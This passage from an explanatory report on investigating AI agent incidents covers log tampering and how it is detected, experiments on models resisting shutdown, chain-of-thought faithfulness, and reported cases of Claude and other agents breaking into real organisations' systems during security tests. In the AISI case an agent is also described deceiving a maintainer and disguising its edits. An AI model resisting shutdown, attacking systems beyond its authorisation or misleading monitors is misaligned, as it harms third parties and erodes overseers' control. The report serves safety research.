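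They also kept a second log outside the harness, which recorded the harness's traffic with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a stricter test, which used another company's model and fixed the rules in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no fabrications in 84 unaltered records.

In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exceptions fixed beforehand. The number of false alarms fell to one after the researchers added exceptions, some of which they wrote after seeing the records. The stricter test is therefore better evidence, although it covered only three harnesses and runs of at most seven minutes.

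People and models did much worse when they had only the harness's log. Human readers identified 37% of altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of unaltered ones. The best model identified 49% and wrongly suspected 5%.

#### Replayed sentences and false test results

Dai and colleagues also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. Newly written text failed in all 65 attempts. Copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record worked all 35 times, because the outside log contained that sentence. This is the text equivalent of replaying old sensor readings, which pass for much the same reason. To prevent it, the researchers let each sentence in the outside log match only one entry. The new rule caught all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also flagged two of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

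In the experiment closest to Natanz, a program changed failed software tests into passes before the results reached either the model or the harness's log. The outside log of the model's traffic agreed with the harness's log because both drew on the same altered text. The record of processes did not depend on that text, and it included each test's exit code. The exit codes exposed the false result in all 11 runs with a failure to hide and raised no false alarms in 14 comparison runs.

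Gaps can also arise without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one message, the harness rejects the message and records neither it nor the rejection. Messages were missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs in the stricter test. The harness was working as designed, but an investigator would have had no sign that anything was missing.

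Dai and colleagues used a language model to audit 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A second audit, using a model from another company, gave the same result.

#### Proving that nothing is missing

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better hashes can't make up for actions left out of a log. An agent that sent only approved emails can leave exactly the same log as one that also sent an unapproved email and didn't record it. Any rule that uses only the log must give the same answer in both cases, so it can't reliably confirm that the agent always had approval.

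If the approval records are complete, one clear violation disproves the claim. To support it, an auditor needs independent evidence that would have shown any violation. In Zhao's invented example, an agent's signed and chained log passes every check and lists three external emails, but the company's mail gateway lists four. The agent might have sent the fourth by a route outside its log, the log might have lost the entry, or a person might have used the same account. The auditor can't reach a finding until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that connected to it, shows who sent the fourth email.

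## Re-running an AI agent to learn why it resisted shutdown

Even a complete, unaltered transcript may not show why an AI agent did something. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models had interfered with a script meant to shut down the computer they were working on. The transcripts left little doubt about what the models had done, but the behaviour could have had more than one cause. Researchers can often put the same model back in the same situation hundreds of times and change one thing, whereas to re-run a drone crash they need a mathematical simulation of the drone.

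### Palisade's experiment

Palisade Research (2025), in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, gave each model a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that its computer would shut down, which would leave the series unfinished. Palisade counted a run as resistance only if the model prevented the shutdown.

OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three models, all OpenAI reasoning models, still interfered in some runs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time they had the instruction. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without it.

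The model may have resisted shutdown because it had a drive to keep running, or because it was confused about priorities, having been told both to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down. Either cause would produce much the same transcript in the original experiment. If the cause was a drive to keep running, the model should resist whenever it faces shutdown, even with no work left to do, and resist more if the shutdown is permanent. If it was confusion, resistance should fall when one instruction is given priority over the other, and disappear when the work is already done.

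### Changing the instructions

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested these predictions in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (July 2025). They first read Gemini 2.5 Pro's chain of thought. When Gemini had been told in advance to accept a shutdown but didn't comply, its reasoning always mentioned completing the task or saving its progress. They then reworded the instructions, ran the task again and compared how often Gemini resisted shutdown.

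In their version, asking for the next problem triggered the shutdown, so a model complied by asking for it immediately. They ran each variant 1,000 times.

| What Gemini was told | Runs in which it complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (the shutdown notice comes as a surprise) | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else; comply by asking for the next problem | 100% |
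| The same, but you will also be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| The original task, with the shutdown request only after the answers are in | 100% |

The 7% is the share of runs in which Gemini complied. Any other action counted as non-compliance, whether it was sabotage or an attempt to hand in its answers early, so the figure can't be compared with Palisade's 79 out of 100.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three variants. With no failures in 500 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level.

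The last row is the best evidence against a drive to keep running, because the shutdown was still coming but no longer conflicted with the task. The third row is harder to interpret because the new wording both ranked the instructions and told the model how to comply. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had noticed that Gemini sometimes made no tool call because it took this to be the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from the clearer explanation of how to comply rather than from the ranking.

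The test with the wiped model kept the clear instruction in place, so it shows that the instruction outweighed any drive to survive, but a weaker drive could still exist. When Palisade used its own instructions and warned models "you will never run again", resistance rose substantially in every model it tested. Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional. A commenter on its post tried nearly the same warning with instructions that awarded points for allowing the shutdown, and saw no appreciable rise in resistance. The warning seems to have mattered most when the instructions left the model some room to resist.

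#### What resistance remained

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions. In the strongest wording, it told models that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". OpenAI's models resisted less than before but still often interfered. The coding model codex-mini interfered with shutdown in 47% of runs after being told to allow it even if it had not finished.

For these runs, Palisade had moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt. This increased resistance, although it should have reduced it, because OpenAI trains its models to prioritise developers' instructions over users' instructions. Palisade could not explain the increase. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wordings in their own set-up, those wordings also worked less well than the ones they had written themselves. Wording therefore explains at least part of the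 difference between the two groups' results.

A later Palisade paper covered thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they were not instructed to allow it. An instruction in the user's message reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs with a clearer instruction and 2% with the strongest wording. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4, so their finding that clear wording removes resistance may not extend to it.

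Thorstad takes the paper as weak evidence of a general problem, because most of the remaining resistance came from one model and the task involved no significant harm. Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe the danger as accidents, where unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended. Palisade argues that developers need to be able to interrupt a model whatever its reason for resisting. In a reply under Palisade's post, one of its researchers called a survival drive only one hypothesis, and mostly not a good explanation of the results. The two groups therefore agree more about the cause than the argument over "self-preservation" might suggest.

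A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post argues that resisting shutdown to finish some maths problems is worrying in itself. Staying switched on helps with almost any task, and safety researchers have long warned that agents might resist shutdown for that reason. One of the two researchers replies that the source of the goal matters. If it came from the prompt, a developer can write limits into the prompt too. A goal built in by training would carry over from one task to the next, and instructions might not override it. The re-runs can't settle the disagreement, because the researchers varied only the goal in the prompt.

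Another experiment, from Anthropic's report on agentic misalignment, is harder to explain by conflicting instructions. In a fictional office scenario, most models blackmailed an executive who was about to replace them, even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement had the same aims. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

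### What a changed re-run can show

The calculation behind these experiments is simple:

effect of a change = rate of the behaviour with the change − rate without it

For Gemini, the advance warning raised compliance by 84 − 7 = 77 percentage points. With 1,000 runs of each version, the standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points, so chance can't explain it.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated the method for ordinary prompts in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). An AI agent finds a surprising response, proposes causes, edits the prompt and samples the model 30 times for each version. In one case, Google's Gemma model misdescribed a short program that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. The program's two inputs were called "max" and "min", although it didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in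 one of 30 responses. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2.

With 30 runs of each version, the standard error of a difference can reach 13 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as having an effect only if it changes the rate by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if the change is 15 points or less. They also filter out edits that change several things at once. Some responses change for no apparent reason. For example, a story's heroine may become Anna instead of Sarah after a slight rewording.

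Re-runs of AI agents have four main limits:

- **Random output.** A model normally picks each word partly at random. Suppose it misbehaves in 20% of runs. If an investigator changes the prompt and the next run goes well, that shows almost nothing, because 80% would have gone well anyway. It would take 14 good runs in a row before luck became an unlikely explanation (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4%).
- **A changed environment.** Rajamanoharan and Nanda had to reconstruct the task from Palisade's published transcripts, because Palisade had not yet released its code. Gemini complied in all of Palisade's tests with an instruction to allow shutdown but in only 84% of theirs. Their stricter count could explain this, but so could a difference in the set-up. After a real incident, the web pages and files the agent read may have changed, and the log may not contain the full context.
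- **Retired models.** Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer re-run it. A test on its successor is a test of a different model. Models with published weights avoid this problem as long as someone keeps a copy.
- **Models that notice a test.** In 33% of the runs where Gemini did not comply with the surprise notice, its reasoning asked whether the notice was part of the challenge. When it had been warned in advance, the figure was 89% of the much smaller number of non-compliant runs. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player may take a warning as part of the puzzle. That is a third candidate cause, and it would make the experiment a poor guide to real work.

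### Stop requests in recorded work

Re-runs based on real work can reduce the last problem. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) takes a recorded transcript, cuts it off at some point, inserts a request to stop and records what a model does next. It used 50 tasks from each of two coding benchmarks and 50 recorded sessions of real developers' work. Running seven models with six wordings of the request at ten positions took 63,000 tests.

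The models could tell a trusted operator from an impostor by checking the request's digital signature. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. In separate runs, the researchers removed the signature check. They also hid stop requests in files and query results, where the correct response was to carry on. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

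| Model | Did not comply, check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

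Fable 5, an Anthropic model, complied with every shutdown request it could verify, ignored 23% of those it could not, and stopped for only one hidden request. This looks more like caution about who sent the request than a drive to keep running. However, the version with the verification check also had extra instructions and a reminder in each request, so the test does not isolate the effect of the check.

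Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the refusals. On Terminal-Bench 2, the model called the request suspicious in 38.6% of its non-compliant responses, but it used the signature check in few of those. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the check confirmed that the request was genuine. In some of these, the model may have been confused about the options. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses from those sessions, it agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

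Unfinished work was another common reason. Kimi K3 confirmed that one request was genuine, then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a completed fix. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recorded work to 1.2% near the end, and claims that the task was nearly finished became more common. On Terminal-Bench 2, non-compliance peaked around the middle and then fell.

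Two other language models rated how likely each transcript was to come from a test. They gave the benchmark transcripts average scores of 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1, and the developers' sessions 0.79. Transcripts of real use in a reference collection scored 0.81, so by these ratings the developers' sessions were about as natural as real use. The models being tested may respond to different clues.

### The chain of thought as evidence

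Rajamanoharan and Nanda used Gemini's reasoning to find a candidate cause, then tested it with re-runs. Palisade couldn't do the same with o3, because OpenAI does not release that model's chain of thought. Instead, Palisade asked the OpenAI models afterwards why they had resisted. They often replied that they had put the developer's instruction to finish the task above the user's instruction to allow shutdown. But the models resisted more often when Palisade put both instructions in the developer's message, so Palisade concluded that the explanation was probably invented after the fact.

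In 2025, Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. Researchers asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length does not indicate completeness.

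Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Among the types of hint, those that appealed to consistency had the lowest rate, 35.5%. The measure is uncertain because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

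An investigator can use such rates in the odds calculation from the first section. Suppose a model mentions a factor in 25% of cases where it mattered and in 5% of cases where it did not (the second figure is invented). If the model mentions the factor, the odds that it mattered are multiplied by 0.25 ÷ 0.05 = 5. If the model doesn't mention it, the odds are multiplied by 0.75 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.8, which is hardly any evidence. For a model that mentions 90% of the factors that matter, the absence of a mention would multiply the odds by about 0.1.

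The rate also depends on where the information came from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models clues to a user's preferences, for example about politics, before asking for an opinion or advice. They put the same text either in the user's message or in a tool call's result. When an answer followed the preference, they checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to adapt to it.

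All 15 models stated this less often when the clue came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary spelled it out. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

This is a problem for investigators of AI agents, because agents get much of their information through tools. A misleading file could change what an agent does and leave less trace in its reasoning than the same words from a user would. However, the experiment tested written answers, and the researchers filled in the tool call themselves, so the rates may differ for agents that choose their own actions.

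Even the reason an agent states may have had no effect on what it did. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each step of a model's written reasoning affects its final answer. When the prompt contained a planted cue, no step had a significant effect in most of Qwen3-1.7B's responses, including the steps that mentioned the cue. This is a very small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

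*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds unfaithful reasoning even when prompts are ordinary and contain no planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

Tools that read a model's internal activity have not yet solved this problem. Karvonen and colleagues gave three of them to an AI agent that had to predict whether an edit would change another model's behaviour. None of the tools made the agent's predictions better than when it had only the transcript.

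### Finding the faulty step

When several agents work together, investigators first have to find where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether language models can do this. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each log, a model must name the responsible agent and the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success.

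*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the benchmark in which agents count the films that appear in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieves a table. At step 16, another compares the rankings and leaves out *Demon Slayer*, although it is in the table. At step 19, the system answers five instead of six. The decisive error is at step 16, because the table was right and the last step only repeated the miscount.

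Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. Zhang and colleagues then had language models read each log all at once, step by step, or by repeatedly choosing the half they judged to contain the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step.

Later systems do better by tracing how information passes from one step to another. *FALAT* (2026) found the exact step in 46.0% of the logs from automatically generated systems and 29.1% of those from a human-designed system. DeFA first maps which steps use the results of earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. It scored best on both agent and exact step among the eight methods that Deng and colleagues compared. The table compares its results using the language model GLM-5.2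 with those of the same model reading each log all at once.

| Benchmark | Method | Responsible agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro (300 text logs) | All at once | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Who&When Pro (300 text logs) | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

A better model alone doesn't seem to be enough. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) finds no consistent improvement with model size when models only read the log.

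According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro's creators inserted a known error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. They did this for 12,326 runs. The Pro labels therefore come from runs that actually took place, whereas the original labels depend on experts imagining what would have happened after a correction. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) similarly calls in its title for alternatives that are actually run.

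The simplest method's score also rises from 17.9% to 69.7% on Pro, so better methods don't account for all of the improvement. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, or some of the original labels may be wrong. Naming the type of error remains difficult even on Pro, where DeFA's best score was 41.0%.

Correctly identifying the decisive step can still help with repairs. When Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that writes instructions for agents, accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. But a decisive error is defined only by what would have happened after the step, not by what led to it. In the shutdown experiments, the decisive step was easy to identify as the tool call that interfered with the script, but identifying it didn't show whether the model had a drive to keep running or was trying to finish its task.

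In the film example, the agent may have misread the table's layout, lost part of the table from its context, or made a random slip. To find out which, an investigator could restart the run just before step 16 and sample it 30 times. If the film is missing from only one sample, the error was probably a slip, but if it is missing from 26, something in the context is producing the error. The investigator can then change the layout, shorten the context or reword the instructions, one at a time, and see which change lowers the error rate.

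## Claude's break-ins during security tests

The models in the shutdown experiments could do no harm outside the test. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during security tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic has given two different answers, six weeks apart, about whether the models knew the targets were real.

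### The search

Irregular, an outside company, built the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), every prompt told Claude that it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products.

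| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Opus 4.6 enters an outside organisation's system. Nobody notices until August |
| April | The earliest of the other incidents takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its own transcripts and stops all its security tests |
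| 24 July | It identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and the three organisations |
| 30 July | It publishes its first account |
| August | It finds the January incident |
| 9 September | It publishes a reassessment |

The July search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had entered a real system. In four of them, Opus 4.7 broke into the same company's systems. Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model accounted for one run each. The two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

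The search had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic found this set, including the January run, while assembling material for outside reviewers. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out the 9.2 million (about 2%) that contained signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

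A transcript can mislead the model that reviews it. When Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitor built on another Claude model, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the targets were simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The larger search started from network addresses, which a model's reasoning can't explain away, but its second stage could have made the same mistake.

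### Three candidate causes

A model might have entered the real systems because it was trying to escape the test, because it wrongly believed they were part of the test, or because it knew they weren't and carried on. "Belief" has a limited meaning here, since an investigator can't observe it directly but can check whether the model behaves differently when the evidence changes.

| Candidate cause | What the transcript should contain | What the model should do in a re-run |
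|---|---|---|
| Deliberate escape | Efforts to get out that don't help to find the flag, or attempts to hide them | Leave the test even when it can finish or abandon the task |
| False belief | Reasoning that treats the targets as part of the exercise | Stop when it learns that they are real and off limits |
| Knowing disregard | Signs that it recognised a real target with no link to the exercise | Carry on regardless |

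The evidence against deliberate escape is good. The models reached the internet by an open route, kept looking for the flag and, according to Anthropic, never tried to hide what they had done. The other two causes are harder to separate, and which one applies differs from model to model.

### Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 worked on its assigned target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found a real company with almost the same name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model wrote in its reasoning that the website was real and its 433 users were real people, but it still downloaded user data and deleted an account. It stopped only when the site stopped responding. The model recognised that the system was real in all four runs, but did not stop for that reason in any of them.

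The model may have thought it had permission, although its behaviour looks like knowing disregard. Anthropic paused the transcript at various points and asked the model about the company and its system. In 89% of its answers the model said the company was real, and in 75% it said it was authorised to access the system. When asked what the system was, it rated a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers as most likely, with an average probability of 47%.

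The company's system contained user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there. A model could have taken these accounts as a sign that the company was part of the exercise, although they may have been traces of earlier break-ins.

Anthropic then edited the transcript shortly before the attack and ran the model again from that point:

| Change to the transcript | Re-runs in which the model acted against the company |
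|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, almost always only reading data |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made no difference, as one would expect if the model already believed it was. Both prohibitions made a large difference, but a model can obey a new instruction whatever it believed before, so these results don't prove that Opus 4.7 had sincerely concluded it had permission.

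In its reasoning, Claude questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of re-runs. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, Claude always conceded that it did not. The question was leading, so the concession is poor evidence of what Claude would have said earlier. Claude's behaviour was consistent with knowing that the target was real and assuming, without checking, that it was allowed to attack it.

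### Mythos 5

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python users install software. It expected a simulated employee of the fictional company to install the package. Instead, 15 real systems installed it before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One system leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that firm's database.

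Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet" and that publishing the package there would be a real attack. One action later, it decided that the internet was simulated. It didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the websites' identities, and it took the date, 2026, as a sign of staging, but the authorities and the date were both genuine. A model's training data ends some time before people use the model, so the correct date can look wrong to it.

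From then on, Claude's reasoning was consistent with a false belief that it was in a simulation. It described 72% of the results it received as part of the simulation and mistook the security scanners for scripted characters. It treated results as signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic suspects that the model was interpreting the evidence to suit its plan. When Anthropic showed the same results one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, they classified 79% as coming from real systems. But those copies didn't see the earlier context, which included a false statement that there was no internet access. That statement was a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation, so bias can't explain the whole gap between 79% and 1%.

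The odds calculation shows how far the prompt could justify the model's conclusion. If the prompt made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each independent sign of a real network halved those odds (these figures are invented), seven signs would reduce them to 99 to 128, making the real internet more likely. But a complete replica of the internet would produce all seven signs, so they would be much weaker evidence for a model that suspected a replica. That model would need a test that a replica was likely to fail. Mythos 5 never tested systematically, even when its plan led it to look for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which few exercises would require.

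#### Changing what the model knew

The re-runs give better evidence than the model's statements. Anthropic added signs that the network was real just before the point where the model had committed to publishing the package. The share of re-runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. If the model had acted outside the test because it falsely believed the target was simulated, it should have done so less often as its doubts increased.

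The evidence doesn't fit well with knowing disregard either. When Anthropic inserted a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model seems to have needed to be nearly certain that the host was real before it would stop. Anthropic calls this recklessness and considers it more serious than an honest mistake.

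The model's own earlier actions also made it more likely to continue. Anthropic re-ran the model from a transcript that already contained harmful or doubtful steps, and in some re-runs inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Without a reminder it never stopped. Because the re-runs started partway through, they are better evidence of how the model continues a course of action than of how it chooses one.

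#### What the model said when asked

The model's answers about its beliefs depended on when Anthropic asked. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400. An investigator who questioned the model only at publication would have found that it firmly believed it was in a simulation.

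The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described the reply as a private note that the operators would not see (27% of cases instead of 13%). When the model admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

Anthropic looked for unspoken doubts with a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tool produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real. These descriptions can contain made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

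### The research model

The research model's assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours, part-way through the task. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet and spent a long time testing whether the connection was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then assumed that neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets and broke into one of them. When the model recognised the name of a real company, it declared the system out of scope and stopped.

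In July, Anthropic cited that decision as the behaviour it most wanted to see, and said the three incidents were consistent with newer models responding better. The re-runs weaken this claim. They started from the point where the model had recognised the company, and it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of them, a rate that one transcript couldn't show. If each stretch of ten actions had offered an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped.

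The company's name still affected the model's behaviour, as the model never backed off when Anthropic replaced the name with an invented one. It backed off every time only when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning the explicit conclusion that the target was real. Its behaviour was therefore more sensitive than Mythos 5's to whether the target was real.

The research model was also biased towards concluding that it was in a simulation. It labelled 31% of the evidence from its tests as signs of the real internet, while a separate copy that saw each item on its own labelled 66% that way. Some of the evidence did suggest a simulation, such as replies that seemed too fast to have crossed a real network. After the tests, Anthropic asked the model whether it had judged the two kinds of evidence by different standards, and it at least partly admitted this every time. Mythos 5 was much less willing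 to admit it.

Further re-runs tested whether the model wanted to escape the test environment or only to finish its task. Anthropic gave it a command for abandoning the exercise if the environment had failed, and promised no penalty for using it. In every re-run, the model used the command within four turns of finding that its target was gone, which a model intent on escape would have had no reason to do.

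### An operational or an alignment failure

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", by which it meant a fault in how the model itself behaves. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in its September reassessment and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

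The test that accident investigators use for contributing factors supports part of the July view, because none of the break-ins would have happened with the internet connection off. But a necessary factor isn't always the main cause. Anthropic put other models at the point where Mythos 5 chose its plan and sampled one turn from each. Mythos 5 declined to go ahead 23% of the time, its successor Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Opus 5 every time. A different model could therefore have prevented the harm on the same faulty network. Removing either factor changes the outcome, as with the drone that crashed because of both a gust and a bad setting, so this test can't show which one the incident was "closer to".

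The comparison is limited because the newer models were continuing another model's work, and Opus 5 almost never declined at the corresponding point in the research model's transcript. Anthropic also built exercises with no permitted solution. These were simulated, so a model that described its surroundings that way was correct. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

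Training decisions are further evidence of an alignment failure. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the version without them, partly because its staff found that version more useful, and now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these exercises scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic found no single root cause.

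The July conclusion is therefore right about how the models reached real systems but wrong about what they did there, most of all in the case of Mythos 5.

Anthropic was investigating its own product. It chose the transcripts, wrote the questions and relied heavily on language models to classify the answers. It has released the Mythos 5 transcript, but outsiders can't run the research model. The reassessment is more credible because it goes against the company's interest, but that reason doesn't apply to its view that current training methods can probably fix these faults.

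Even in September, Anthropic said that it trusted the models' reasoning and answers more than the re-runs, because researchers have more experience interpreting the reasoning and answers. This choice is debatable for questions about what a model believes, because a chain of thought may leave out what drives the model, and the models' statements had misled Anthropic in July. Small details of an edit can change the result of a re-run, but re-runs measure what the model does.

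### The fourth incident and METR's review

The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abandon it, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it found an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information.

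Claude never called the environment simulated in its reasoning. It described the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, and raised the possibility that they were unrelated in 1%. Its failed attempts to quit are strong evidence against deliberate escape, and a working quit command might well have prevented the break-in. Anthropic has examined this run in less depth than the others.

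An outside review would check all of this. In July Anthropic was in talks with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and by 9 September the two had signed an agreement covering all four incidents. The agreement gave METR access to transcripts from a wider period and allowed employees to share confidential information. Its initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of November 2026, no METR findings on the four incidents appear to be public. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

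The terms of access will affect how much weight the findings deserve. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's assessment of a different document, but it removed nothing. In October, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Under the new terms, METR can publish assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions such as customer data, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

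### The UK institute's incident

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, helps show how much the false statement about internet access explains. AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge across seven models. In 10 of them, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

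In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It used several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI suggests four contributing factors:

- The agents pursued the goal persistently and tried routes that nobody had intended.
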